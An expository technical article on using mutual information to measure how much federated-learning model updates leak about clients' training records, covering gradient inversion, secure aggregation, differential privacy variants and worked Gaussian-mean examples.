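# Mutual information as a measure of training-data leakage in federated learning, and its relation to generalisation

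## Federated learning, data leakage and the information theory needed

In federated learning, many parties train one machine-learning model together while each keeps its own data. Each party, or client, trains on its own records and sends model weights or updates to a central server, which combines them into a shared model. A client can be a phone or an institution such as a hospital. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, because people's photos and messages make good training data but are often too private to upload. *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (2026) lists uses including keyboard prediction, clinical models across hospitals and fraud detection across banks.

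In federated learning, the training records stay with their owners, but the model weights depend on those records, and someone who sees the weights can sometimes infer information about the records. Mutual information measures how much knowing one random variable reduces uncertainty about another, so it is a natural way to quantify this leakage. It also appears in bounds on how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data.

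### One training round

Suppose K clients hold n records each. Z(k,i) is record i of client k, S(k) is client k's whole dataset, and a loss ℓ(w,z) measures how badly a model with weights w does on a record z. The aim is to find weights with a low average loss over all the records. (Real clients hold unequal amounts of data, and the server then weights its average by dataset size. Equal sizes keep the formulas short.)

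Training goes in rounds. The server picks a random set of clients, here all K, and sends each one the current global model Ŵ. Each client computes a result from Ŵ and its own data and sends it back. The server averages the results into a new global model for the next round.

In FedSGD a client sends back one gradient, g(k): the vector that shows how its average loss would change with each weight, starting from Ŵ. Clients often compute it on a batch, a random subset of their records. The server then moves the global model a small step against the average gradient, with η as the step size:

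Ŵ(new) = Ŵ − η · (1/K) · Σₖ g(k)

The result is the same if each client takes the step itself, W(k) = Ŵ − η·g(k), and the server averages the local models W(k). McMahan and colleagues used this form to let each client take many steps before the averaging, which gives FedAvg. A client with 600 records that makes 20 passes over them in batches of 50 takes 240 steps per round. With one pass and a single batch of all the records, FedAvg is the same as FedSGD.

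The extra local work reduces communication, which is the scarce resource on phones. In experiments by McMahan and colleagues, FedAvg needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than synchronised gradient descent. Averaging the weights of neural networks does not always work. They got a bad result when they averaged two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random weights. When the networks started from the same weights and trained on different data, the average had a lower loss on the full training set than either network. Clients in a federated round also start from the same weights, Ŵ.

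### What the server sees

The usual attacker in this literature is the honest-but-curious server. It follows the protocol without tampering with the model, the loss or the clients' software, but tries to reconstruct private data from the updates it receives. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, take this to be the assumption behind most deployed systems. Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, also let the server collude with some of the clients, who share everything they know. Other clients and eavesdroppers can attack too, as Bai, Hu and colleagues (2024) note in their survey, *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*. A server that sends clients weights chosen to make them leak more is a stronger, active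 attacker.

In the plain protocol, the server receives each client's message separately. Under FedSGD, the message is an exact gradient at weights the server already has. Under FedAvg, the server has only the global model it sent out and the local model the client returned, not the steps in between. In *Deep Leakage with Generative Flow Matching Denoiser*, Baglin, Zhu and Hadfield (2026) also include the number of local records in the server's information, since the client reports it along with its weights.

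Secure aggregation uses cryptography to let the server learn only the sum of the clients' updates. The protocol of Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, uses masks that cancel. Suppose two clients hold the numbers 5 and 9, work modulo 100, and agree on a random mask, 37. One adds the mask and sends 42, and the other subtracts it and sends 72. Either message alone looks like a uniformly random number, but they sum to 114, which is 14 modulo 100, the same as 5 + 9. With more clients, each pair shares a mask for every entry of the update. Phones drop out constantly, which would leave some masks uncancelled, so each client also splits its secrets into pieces and shares them among the others. If enough clients remain, they can together remove the uncancelled masks. For 1,024 clients and updates of about a million 16-bit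 entries, the protocol requires 1.73 times the traffic of sending the updates in the clear.

In a keyboard model, for example, a single update can show which words its owner typed. Bonawitz and colleagues note that the sum of a group's updates shows that one or more members typed a word, but not who.

### Why an update can give away a record

Sometimes a gradient leaks information about a client's data without a sophisticated attack. McMahan and colleagues observed in a footnote that if the model's inputs are word counts and the client sends the gradient over all its data, the nonzero entries show exactly which words the user entered.

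In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives the whole input x, and the gradients a client sends can reveal it. A neuron computes a = w·x + b, and the rest of the network turns a into a loss. Let c be the derivative of the loss with respect to a. The gradient for the weights w is then c·x and the gradient for the bias b is c, so dividing the first by the second gives x, provided c is not zero. If x = (0.2, 0.9) and c = −0.5, the client sends (−0.10, −0.45) and −0.5, and dividing recovers x. *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Eltaras, Malluhi and colleagues, 2025) starts from this ratio and works backwards through the preceding convolutional layers.

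When a batch contains several records, the gradient sums their contributions, so the ratio is a mixture of their inputs. Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, show that with the right scaling the layer's gradients are affine combinations of the inputs (the coefficients sum to one), and they use this to narrow the search for the original inputs.

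Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, go further and separate the mixed records. Their networks use ReLU, an activation function that outputs zero whenever a is negative, so a neuron adds to the gradient only for records that activate it. If only one record in the batch activates a neuron, the ratio equals that record exactly. The attacker computes this record's contribution to the whole gradient, subtracts it, looks for neurons that now have a single record left, and repeats the process until no such neurons remain. Using one FedSGD round and a passive server, the attack recovered 99.7% of the images in batches of 64 from ImageNet, a standard photo collection, and 94.7% in batches of 128.

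The conditions favoured the attack, since the network had a fully connected first layer of 1,000 neurons with freshly randomised weights. At batch size 256 the recovery rate fell to 17.5%, and for MNIST handwritten digits it was already below 2% at batch size 128. The attack recovered unusual images first, so the risk is not spread evenly over a client's records. It does not yet cover FedAvg, but Baglin and colleagues attacked FedAvg clients that had trained on five local batches, and recovered small images with a structural similarity of 0.62 to the originals, where 1 is a perfect match. Adding random noise with standard deviation 0.001 to the updates cut the similarity to 0.47, but also cut the model's accuracy from 70% to 60%. Twice that noise left the model no better than guessing among the ten classes.

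Valadi and colleagues are much less worried about leakage. Even when they gave the attacker single-image batches and the correct labels, only one of five modern ImageNet architectures yielded partly recognisable pictures. Their result does not contradict the recovery rates above, because they used different networks and tested only attacks that search for an input whose gradient matches the observed one, not closed-form methods. A failed attack is weak evidence of safety, since a better one may succeed. Valadi and colleagues also describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The privacy authority concluded that the local weights might contain sensitive information that an attack could expose, and the project did not continue. A regulator in that position would want to know how much the weights could reveal to any attacker,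 including one using methods not yet developed.

### Entropy, relative entropy and mutual information

Information theory offers such a measure. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, give the full theory, of which the study of leakage needs only a few definitions. The entropy of a random quantity X with finitely many values is its average surprise:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x)

Entropy and mutual information are measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms. One bit is ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats. A fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit.

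Relative entropy compares two distributions P and Q over the same values:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

It is zero when P and Q agree and positive otherwise, and swapping P and Q usually changes it. Mutual information is the relative entropy between the true joint distribution of X and Y and the one they would have if they were independent:

I(X;Y) = D( P(X,Y) ‖ P(X)·P(Y) )

For discrete quantities this equals H(X) − H(X|Y), the entropy of X minus its average entropy given Y. Mutual information is symmetric in X and Y, and it is zero only if they are independent. For continuous quantities, integrals replace the sums and the value can be infinite, for example when Y is an exact copy of X.

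Suppose a fair bit X passes through a channel that flips it 10% of the time, and let Y be the output. Y is also a fair bit, so H(Y) = 0.693 nats. Given X, the only uncertainty left in Y is whether the flip happened, which has entropy −0.1 ln 0.1 − 0.9 ln 0.9 = 0.325 nats. So I(X;Y) = 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats, or 0.531 bits. The relative entropy definition gives the same result. The joint distribution puts 0.45 on each of the two matching pairs and 0.05 on each mismatch, while independence would put 0.25 on all four, so the relative entropy is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 = 0.368 nats. Although Y carries only about half a bit of information about X, someone who sees Y can guess X correctly 90% of the time.

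Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|V), is the information Y gives about X to someone who already knows V, averaged over V. It can be larger than I(X;Y). In the masking example, the message 42 gives no information about the number 5 to someone who does not know the mask, but someone who knows that the mask is 37 can work out the number exactly.

The chain rule splits the information about a pair into parts:

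I(X₁,X₂;Y) = I(X₁;Y) + I(X₂;Y|X₁)

Repeatedly applying the chain rule for mutual information splits I(S(k);W(k)), the information a local model contains about a client's dataset, into a sum of n terms, one per record, each conditional on the records before it.

The data processing inequality is the theorem that further computation on an output cannot increase its information about the input. If V depends on X only through Y, then I(X;V) ≤ I(X;Y). If the bit from the example passes through a second channel of the same kind, the two channels together flip it 18% of the time, and the information drops from 0.368 to 0.222 nats. In a federated round with independent client datasets, the global model depends on S(k) only through W(k), so it cannot contain more information about client k's data than the local model did.

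McMahan and colleagues used this inequality to defend federated learning, arguing that updates never contain more information than the raw data and generally contain "much less". The first claim is a theorem, but a weak one, because it would hold even if a client uploaded its whole dataset. The claim that updates generally contain "much less" is empirical, and it fails for a single record in the example above, where one gradient is divided by another.

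Mutual information also gives a compact form to the promise of secure aggregation. Write M(k) for the masked message that client k sends. Leaving colluding clients aside, Elkordy and colleagues state the guarantee as

I( M(1),…,M(K) ; W(1),…,W(K) | Σₖ W(k) ) = 0

If the masks are truly random, the masked messages reveal nothing beyond the sum. The working protocol expands its masks from short seeds, so its guarantee is that no feasible computation can distinguish them from truly random masks. The sum itself may still leak information about the training data, and Elkordy and colleagues bound how much.

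### Generalisation error and differential privacy

Generalisation error is a model's expected loss on new data minus its average loss on the training data. A large value indicates overfitting, which means the model has fitted peculiarities of its training records that do not carry over to other records.

Differential privacy (DP) is a worst-case limit on how much any one entry in the data can affect the output. A randomised training algorithm satisfies it with parameter ε if, for any two datasets that differ in one entry, no set of outcomes is more than e^ε times as probable under one as under the other. An entry can be a single record or everything one client holds. If the client is a hospital, record-level DP hides whether a particular patient's file was in its data, while client-level DP hides whether the hospital took part, which is a much stronger requirement when the hospital has many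 records. When the clients are phones, each usually belongs to one person, so record-level DP would hide a single message but leave the owner's general habits exposed.

In the noisy channel, a given output is at most nine times as likely under one input as under the other, so ε = ln 9 ≈ 2.2 for any distribution of X. Mutual information depends on that distribution. If X is 1 in 99% of cases, I(X;Y) falls from 0.368 to 0.017 nats, because there is little left to learn about a bit that is nearly always 1, but ε is unchanged, even for the rare person whose bit is 0.

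Yagli, Dytso and Poor (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Bounds on the Generalization Error and Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning*, studied overfitting and privacy in one framework, using the mutual information between records and weights for both. Intuitively, weights that carry little information about the records can neither expose them nor have fitted them too closely. *Generalization in Federated Learning* (2025) states that "good client privacy implies good generalization". For this to hold, the mutual information must limit both what an attacker can learn about a person and how far a model's training error can differ from its error on new data. It is not clear in advance that the same small value will be enough for both.

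## How much a model reveals about one record

How much someone learns from a model depends on what they already know. Suppose a client trains weights W on a dataset S of n records, Z₁ to Zₙ, and write S₋ᵢ for all the records except Zᵢ. An attacker who knows the distribution of the data and the training algorithm, but none of the records, learns on average

I(Zᵢ;W)

about record i. This is the unconditional leakage. An attacker who also knows every other record learns

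I(Zᵢ;W|S₋ᵢ)

which is the conditional leakage given all the other records.

In the differential privacy literature, a strong adversary is someone who knows all the records but one. Few real attackers know that much, but some come close. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (2025) notes that the assumption covers attackers who plant their own records in the training data. In federated learning, clients who collude with the server know all of their own records.

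### When the records are independent

If the records are independent, the unconditional leakage is never larger than the conditional leakage. To prove this, apply the chain rule in both orders to the information that W and S₋ᵢ together give about Zᵢ:

I(Zᵢ;W,S₋ᵢ) = I(Zᵢ;S₋ᵢ) + I(Zᵢ;W|S₋ᵢ)

I(Zᵢ;W,S₋ᵢ) = I(Zᵢ;W) + I(Zᵢ;S₋ᵢ|W)

Independence makes I(Zᵢ;S₋ᵢ) zero, so

I(Zᵢ;W|S₋ᵢ) = I(Zᵢ;W) + I(Zᵢ;S₋ᵢ|W) ≥ I(Zᵢ;W)

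*Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (Bu, Zou and Veeravalli, 2019) proves the inequality this way. The gap, I(Zᵢ;S₋ᵢ|W), measures how dependent record i and the other records become once the weights are known.

A model can have zero unconditional leakage about a record and still let someone who knows the other records recover it exactly. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be independent fair bits, and let W be their XOR, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. W is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever Z₁ is, so the unconditional leakage is zero. Someone who knows Z₂ can work out Z₁ exactly from W, so the conditional leakage is one bit. Secure aggregation relies on the same arithmetic, with a random mask in place of the second record.

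Training a real model rarely amounts to an XOR, but averaging behaves in a similar way. Suppose the records are numbers and the loss is the squared distance (w − z)². The weight with the lowest average loss is then the mean of the records, W = (Z₁ + … + Zₙ)/n. Both Bu and colleagues and Yagli and colleagues use this example because they can calculate everything in it exactly. Let the records be independent and normal with variance σ². The mean has variance σ²/n. Once an attacker knows Zᵢ, the other n − 1 records still leave a variance of (n−1)σ²/n². For normal variables the mutual information is half the logarithm of the ratio of these variances:

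I(Zᵢ;W) = ½ ln( n/(n−1) )

With 100 records this is 0.005 nats, and σ has dropped out. If each record has d independent coordinates, the leakage is d times as large. A strong adversary simply computes Zᵢ = nW − (the sum of the others), and since this gives a real number exactly, the conditional leakage is infinite. (A computer stores finitely many digits, so in practice the leakage is everything the stored record contains.)

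Most of this jump comes when the attacker already knows nearly all the other records. An attacker who knows m of them gains ½ ln((n−m)/(n−m−1)) nats about record i. With 100 records, that is 0.010 nats for someone who knows 50 of the others, 0.053 for someone who knows 90, and 0.35 for someone who knows 98. The gain becomes infinite only when they know all 99.

Adding a little noise also makes the conditional leakage finite. If the client adds normal noise with standard deviation τ to the mean, the leakage is ½ ln(1 + σ²/(n²τ²)). For 100 records and τ = σ/100, it is 0.35 nats. The mean of 100 records already has a standard deviation of σ/10 from sample to sample, so noise a tenth that size barely reduces accuracy.

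### When the records are copies of each other

The inequality can reverse when the records are dependent, as an example in *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint* (Cuff and Yu, 2016) shows. The owner of a dataset with n yes-or-no entries publishes their mean plus Laplace noise (a two-sided exponential distribution) of scale 1/(nε), which is enough for ε-DP. Suppose all the entries equal the result of a single fair coin flip. A strong adversary already knows the last entry from the others, so the conditional leakage is zero. An attacker who knows nothing sees a noisy number close to either 0 or 1. With 1,000 entries and ε = 0.1, the noise has scale 0.01 and the chance of guessing the wrong value is about one in 10²², so the unconditional leakage is almost a full bit.

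In general, the two leakages differ by

I(Zᵢ;W|S₋ᵢ) − I(Zᵢ;W) = I(Zᵢ;S₋ᵢ|W) − I(Zᵢ;S₋ᵢ)

so the order depends on whether the records are more dependent on each other before or after someone sees the weights. Client data often contain near-copies, such as several photos of one scene on a phone or several scans of one patient in a hospital.

Protection against the strong adversary therefore extends to weaker attackers only for what a record itself contributes, although it is often argued to cover them fully. *Statistical Privacy* (2025) describes the entries as protected "in an optimal way" if DP holds against such an adversary, and *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* argues that a limit on the strong adversary's success also limits weaker attacks. For example, if one of 1,000 people changed their answer, the published mean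 would hardly move. *Interpreting Network Differential Privacy* (2025) distinguishes "your secrets", which others can learn only if you share information about them, from "secrets about you", which other people's data may also expose. DP protects the former but gives no general guarantee for the latter.

Client-level DP would cover duplicates inside one client's dataset, but it would not help if two hospitals held the same patient's scans.

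Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Maximal Per-Record Leakage and Leakage-Distortion Functions for Privacy Mechanisms*, limit the unconditional leakage directly. They find that, with no restriction on the data, leakage is greatest when one record determines all the others, as with exact copies. They exclude this case by assuming that the attacker has at least b bits of uncertainty about the whole dataset, then search for the worst remaining distribution. Their algorithm guarantees only a local maximum, so it may underestimate the leakage. They tested it on small problems such as noisy bits and modular sums. It is also hard to choose b for a real client.

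### A cap for every record and every data distribution

Cuff and Yu's own proposal keeps the conditioning. An algorithm satisfies mutual-information differential privacy at level κ if

I(Zᵢ;W|S₋ᵢ) ≤ κ

for every record i and every joint distribution of the dataset, including distributions where the records depend on each other.

The mutual information between one record and the output is conditioned on the other records because differential privacy (DP) does so implicitly. DP compares two datasets that differ in one entry, so it limits what the output reveals about that entry to someone who knows the rest. Earlier work had mostly related DP to the unconditional information between the whole dataset and the output. An algorithm that outputs the XOR of all the records shows why unconditional information does not capture DP. If the records are fair independent bits, the output has zero unconditional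 mutual information with each record. But changing any one record always changes the output, so the algorithm does not satisfy ε-DP for any finite ε.

The worst input distribution is used because mutual information, unlike ε, shrinks when the revealing inputs are rare, as with a bit that is 1 in 99% of cases. *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which mutual information falls to zero while ε stays fixed.

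Using the worst distribution without conditioning would be too strict, because no one could publish an accurate average. The worst case would include a dataset of identical entries, whose average reveals every entry.

The conditional leakage is an average over the possible values of the other records, so it cannot exceed the leakage at the worst of these values, and it equals that leakage when the distribution fixes the other records there. *Diffusion Sensitivity Geometry and Strong Duality for Optimal Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs* (Do and Alabi, 2026) uses this to rewrite the cap as a channel capacity, the most information a noisy channel can carry for any distribution of its input. Here the input is one record, the output is W, and the other records are held constant.

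### Between two kinds of differential privacy

Many private algorithms satisfy only a relaxed form of DP. Under (ε,δ)-DP, the probability of any set of outcomes under one dataset is at most e^ε times its probability under a neighbouring one, plus δ. Cuff and Yu's main theorem places their mutual-information cap between ε-DP and (ε,δ)-DP in strength. Any ε-DP algorithm satisfies such a cap, which goes to zero with ε, and any algorithm with cap κ satisfies (0, √(2κ))-DP. With κ = 0.005, for example, changing one record cannot change the probability of any outcome by more than 0.1.

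The proof that the cap implies (ε,δ)-DP needs the cap to hold for the worst-case distribution. For any two datasets that differ in one record, the cap then applies when each is equally likely to be the real one, so W carries at most κ nats about which dataset is real. If some outcome were much more likely under one dataset than under the other, W would carry more.

The cap on leakage about one record does not imply ε-DP. Suppose a record takes one of 100 values, and the algorithm outputs a random value other than the true one. This is a limiting case of another example by Alvim and colleagues. The output leaks at most ln(100/99) ≈ 0.01 nats about the record, but it always rules out one value, so the algorithm does not satisfy ε-DP for any finite ε. Gaussian noise, the usual choice for private training, does not satisfy ε-DP either, because outputs far out in its tails can be arbitrarily more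 likely under one dataset than under another. It can still satisfy a small cap. If a record has two possible values, and switching between them shifts the output by one standard deviation of the noise, Do and Alabi's formulas limit the leakage to 0.125 nats.

(ε,δ)-DP does not always cap the leakage either. *Residual-PAC Privacy* (2025) discusses a "name-and-shame" algorithm that publishes each record in full with a small probability δ and otherwise publishes nothing about it. This algorithm satisfies (0,δ)-DP, but if a record has N equally likely values, the leakage is δ ln N nats, which grows with the size of the record. With δ = 0.001, it is one bit for a 1,000-bit record and infinite for a real number drawn from a continuous distribution.

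Cuff and Yu prove that their cap and (ε,δ)-DP are equivalent if either the records or the outputs have a limited number of possible values. All digital data meet this condition, but the equivalence means only that a strong enough guarantee of one kind implies a guarantee of the other, and the resulting numbers can be useless. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which takes 24,576 bits, their conversion turns (0.1, 10⁻⁵)-DP into a cap of about 2,460 bits. The cap is this high because the conversion first replaces ε = 0.1 with a δ of 0.05, and then has to allow for a 5% chance that the algorithm publishes the whole image. For ε = 0.1 with no δ, the cap is 0.005 nats, or about 0.007 bits.

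If each output satisfies a cap of κ even for someone who has seen the earlier ones, then by the chain rule T outputs together satisfy a cap of Tκ. In federated learning, the outputs would be the models from successive rounds. An algorithm that reuses its randomness can fail this condition, as in Cuff and Yu's example of a database that first publishes a record under a random mask and then publishes the mask.

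A cap on the conditional leakage about each record does not extend to groups of records as ε-DP does. Under ε-DP, changing k records changes the output probabilities by a factor of at most e^(kε). Cuff and Yu describe an algorithm for two records that publishes nothing except with a small probability η, when it publishes their common value if they are equal and an error symbol if they are not. Someone who knows one record can learn only whether the other is equal to it, so the conditional leakage is at most η ln 2. But if the two records are always equal, there is no limit on how much the output can reveal about the pair. A small cap per record therefore does not by itself protect a client's whole dataset, whereas ε-DP gives a weak limit of nε nats for a dataset of n records.

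Every ε-DP algorithm satisfies a corresponding cap on mutual information, so an algorithm that exceeds the cap cannot be ε-DP. *Pufferfish Privacy* (2022) proposes audits that look for such violations by estimating mutual information from samples. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the dimension of the data, so the audits use sliced mutual information instead, a weaker quantity that detects fewer violations.

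### Converting ε into nats

To find the cap that ε-DP implies, compare the output distributions of two datasets that differ in one record. Let r be the probability of an output under the first dataset divided by its probability under the second. Under ε-DP, r always lies between e^(−ε) and e^ε, and its average over the outputs of the second dataset is 1. The relative entropy between the distributions is the average of r ln r. This function is convex, so its average is largest if r takes only the two extreme values. For the average of r to be 1, it must equal e^ε with probability 1/(e^ε + 1) and e^(−ε) otherwise, which gives

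D(P‖Q) ≤ ε(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1)

The same limit applies to the conditional leakage. With the other records fixed, this leakage is the average relative entropy between the output distribution for the actual record and a mixture of the output distributions for all its possible values. Relative entropy is convex, so the relative entropy to the mixture is at most the average relative entropy to its components, and each component comes from a dataset that differs from the actual one in at most one record.

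The result is always below both ε and ε²/2. Cuff and Yu also give a simpler but looser form, min(ε, ε²). In nats:

| ε | ε(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) | ε²/2 | min(ε, ε²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.122 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.52 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 7.99 | 32 | 8 |

Even the tightest of these caps on leakage is conservative. A channel that flips a fair bit 10% of the time has ε = ln 9, and the relative entropy between its two output distributions is 1.76 nats, the maximum for that ε. But the channel leaks only 0.368 nats, and no channel could leak more than 0.693 nats about a single bit. For a bit and a small ε, the maximum leakage is about ε²/8, a quarter of the tightest cap.

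Other papers use different constants, partly because they measure different things. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) uses ½ε² per record for independent records. *Information-Theoretic Approaches to Differential Privacy* (Ünsal and Önen, 2022) presents an older bound by McGregor and colleagues for a protocol between two parties with n records each. The bound is 3εn for all the records together, or 1.5ε²n if the records are fair independent bits. These figures are in bits, with the constants rounded up, and cover 2n records, so they come to about ε and ε²/2 nats per record. Later work applied the 3εn form to a single party with n records, where it is about twice as loose. Alvim and colleagues' bound also goes to zero with ε, but it depends on the output probabilities of the particular algorithm.

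The cap also depends on which datasets count as neighbours. The formula applies when neighbours differ by replacing one record, but some papers define ε-DP by adding or removing a record. As Alvim and colleagues prove, a replacement is then a removal followed by an addition, and its privacy loss can reach 2ε. An algorithm with ε = 1 under the add-or-remove definition has a cap of 1.52 nats, not 0.46.

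The caps also hold for the unconditional leakage if the records are independent, by the inequality proved above. If the records are dependent, the caps hold only for the strong adversary.

### Yagli, Dytso and Poor's version for clients

Yagli and colleagues adapted Cuff and Yu's definition to federated learning. They assume that client k's records are independent draws from a fixed distribution π(k), and define the privacy leakage about that client as the largest value, over its records i, of

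I( Z(k,i) ; Ŵ | the other records of client k )

They call this Bayesian because it fixes the data distribution instead of assuming the worst one. They chose it over ε-DP mainly because it is easier to calculate.

When the distribution is fixed, the result depends on it as well as on the algorithm, so a small value may only reflect that revealing records are rare. The result also holds only if the clients' data follow the assumed distribution, and the true distribution is usually unknown. *Rethinking Federated Learning Over the Air* (2025) deliberately makes a similar choice, on the grounds that the worst cases covered by DP are unlikely. It measures the average information that the global gradient gives about one client's gradient, given the global gradients of earlier rounds.

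Yagli and colleagues also assume an attacker who knows less. Their definition conditions only on the other records of the target's client, so the records of all other clients act as noise that hides the target. If two clients each hold one fair bit and the global model is the XOR of the two, the leakage is zero by this definition and one bit by Cuff and Yu's. Zero is right for an outsider who sees only Ŵ, but wrong if the attacker is the other client or a server in the plain protocol, which receives the local model W(k) before any averaging.

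The assumption of independent draws weakens even the worst-case version. Yagli and colleagues restate Cuff and Yu's definition with the worst case taken only over datasets whose records are independent draws from one distribution. Suppose an algorithm reports whether exactly one of 100 patients has a certain disease. Under Cuff and Yu's original definition, the other 99 patients can all be healthy while the last is equally likely to be healthy or ill, so the report reveals a full bit (0.69 nats) about the last patient. With independent draws from one distribution, the other 99 are likely to all be healthy only if the disease is rare, and then there is little to learn about the last patient. The leakage peaks at about 0.04 nats, when 1.4% of people have the disease.

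The name can also mislead, because the earlier Bayesian differential privacy is a stronger requirement. According to Cuff and Yu, it fixes the distribution but protects against attackers who know any subset of the other records, including none. This would rule out the leak from identical entries. Yagli and colleagues also fix the distribution, but they consider only an attacker who knows all the other records of one client.

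With a single client, that attacker knows every record but one, so the leakage in the Gaussian-mean example is infinite, as before. With two or more clients, the leakage is finite even without added noise.

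## What averaging the clients' models does to the leakage

In the Gaussian-mean example, a second client makes the leakage finite because its records also go into the global model and obscure the first client's. How much they obscure depends on what the attacker sees and knows. If the clients' datasets are independent, then by the data processing inequality, the global model after one round leaks no more about a record than the local model did.

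The inequality applies because record Z(k,i) can affect the global model only through client k's local model, whatever rule the server uses to combine the local models:

Z(k,i) → W(k) → Ŵ

This is a Markov chain, which means that Ŵ gives no further information about the record to someone who already knows W(k). Applying the chain rule for mutual information in both orders gives

I(Z(k,i);W(k)) = I(Z(k,i);Ŵ) + I(Z(k,i);W(k)|Ŵ)

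The last term is the information that aggregation removes. It cannot be negative, so I(Z(k,i);Ŵ) ≤ I(Z(k,i);W(k)). The same argument works for an attacker who knows client k's other records.

Barnes, Dytso and Poor (2022) point out in *Improved Information Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Distributed and Federated Learning* that a bound relying on the inequality alone does not improve as more clients join, because the inequality would hold even if aggregation destroyed no information.

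The inequality can fail if the clients' data are dependent. Suppose two hospitals treat the same patient, and each local model equals the patient's normally distributed value plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the value. Each local model leaks ½ ln 2 ≈ 0.35 nats about the value. Averaging the two models halves the variance of the noise, so the global model leaks ½ ln 3 ≈ 0.55 nats.

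### Ten clients with ten records each

Suppose ten clients hold ten records each, all independent normal random variables with the same variance. Each client sends the mean of its records, and the server averages the ten means, so the global model is the mean of all 100 records. The unconditional leakage about one record is ½ ln(10/9) = 0.0527 nats from its client's local model and ½ ln(100/99) = 0.0050 nats from the global model.

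The attacker in Yagli and colleagues' definition also knows the client's other nine records. From the local model, this attacker could compute the tenth record exactly. In the global model, the 90 records of the other clients still hide it, and the leakage is ½ ln(91/90) = 0.0055 nats. For K clients with n records each, the formula is

½ ln( 1 + 1/(n(K−1)) )

With ten records per client, this gives a leakage of 0.0477 nats for two clients, 0.0055 for ten and 0.0005 for 100. Yagli and colleagues write instead that the leakage "increases, fairly fast" with the number of users. This must be a slip, because they conclude in the same sentence that having many users protects each of them.

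Averaging protects a client less when its data vary more than the other clients' data. Yagli and colleagues also give the formula for clients whose data have different variances, where a client's leakage depends on its variance relative to the total variance of the other clients' records. If one of the ten clients has records with ten times the standard deviation of everyone else's, its leakage rises from 0.0055 to 0.37 nats, while the leakage of each of the other nine falls to 0.0005 nats.

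### Who averaging protects against

The average of the ten local means equals the mean that a central server would compute from the 100 pooled records, so distributing the task changes neither the output nor its accuracy. Yagli and colleagues nevertheless conclude that it gives users an "inherent privacy", contrasting finite leakage with many clients to infinite leakage when a single server holds all the data. The leakage differs because the attacker is defined as knowing 99 other records in the central case but only nine in the distributed case. An attacker who knows all 99 can also compute the last record from the federated average.

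The leakage about one of client k's records for different attackers is:

| The attacker sees | The attacker already knows | Leakage (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| W(k) | no records | 0.0527 |
| W(k) | client k's other 9 records | infinite |
| Ŵ | no records | 0.0050 |
| Ŵ | client k's other 9 records | 0.0055 |
| Ŵ | client k's other 9 records and 8 of the other 9 local models | 0.0477 |
| Ŵ | all 9 of the other local models | 0.0527 |
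| Ŵ | all 99 other records | infinite |

A server that colludes with the nine other clients can subtract their models from the sum and recover W(k), without needing their records. Elkordy and colleagues therefore count only the honest clients in the sum, and they leave out clients who drop out of the round because they contribute nothing.

In the plain protocol, the server receives every local model, so it can learn about a client's data without colluding with anyone. Yagli and colleagues expect the server to learn less about any one client as more clients join, but under their own definition of distributed learning, it learns as much from client k's local model, W(k), with 1,000 clients as with two. Their result applies to a server that uses secure aggregation and to people who see only the global model, such as its eventual users or clients who do not collude.

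Even against these attackers, averaging gives no worst-case guarantee. Elkordy and colleagues use a counterexample to show that the other clients' updates cannot always serve as the noise in differential privacy (DP). If those updates are all zero in some entries where client k's is not, the sum contains client k's entries unchanged and does not satisfy DP for any finite ε. In a keyboard model, this could happen with a word that only one person typed. Elkordy and colleagues consider it very unlikely in practice, and rule it out in their analysis by assuming that all clients draw their data from the same distribution.

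### Several rounds

In the first round, no client has seen anything that depends on another client's data. From the second round on, every client trains from a global model that contains some information about the record Z(k,i), so the other clients' local models also depend on that record. Information about the record can then reach the global model without passing through client k's latest local model, so the simple Markov chain no longer holds.

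The chain rule handles this by splitting the total leakage into rounds. If Ŵₜ is the global model after round t, the information that T global models give about client k's dataset is

I(S(k);Ŵ₁,…,Ŵ_T) = Σₜ I(S(k);Ŵₜ|Ŵ₁,…,Ŵₜ₋₁)

Each term is the extra information that round t gives someone who has already seen all the earlier global models. Given those models, the other clients' new updates depend only on their own data and random choices. But the clients' datasets are no longer independent once the attacker has seen an average computed from them. If two clients hold one number each and the average is 5, a client holding 7 means the other holds 3. Rangwala, Sinnott and Buyya (2026), in *Topology-Aware Differential Privacy in Hierarchical Federated Learning*, avoid this problem by conditioning on the other clients' data as well as on the earlier outputs. If the clients' data are dependent from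 the start, they add a term for what the other clients' data already reveal about client k.

The rounds are easier to analyse separately if clients use fresh data each time, as Yagli and colleagues assume. They split each client's dataset into T batches and use one per round, so later global models depend on a record only through the global model of the round that used it. Someone who has seen that model and the one before it learns nothing more about the record from later rounds.

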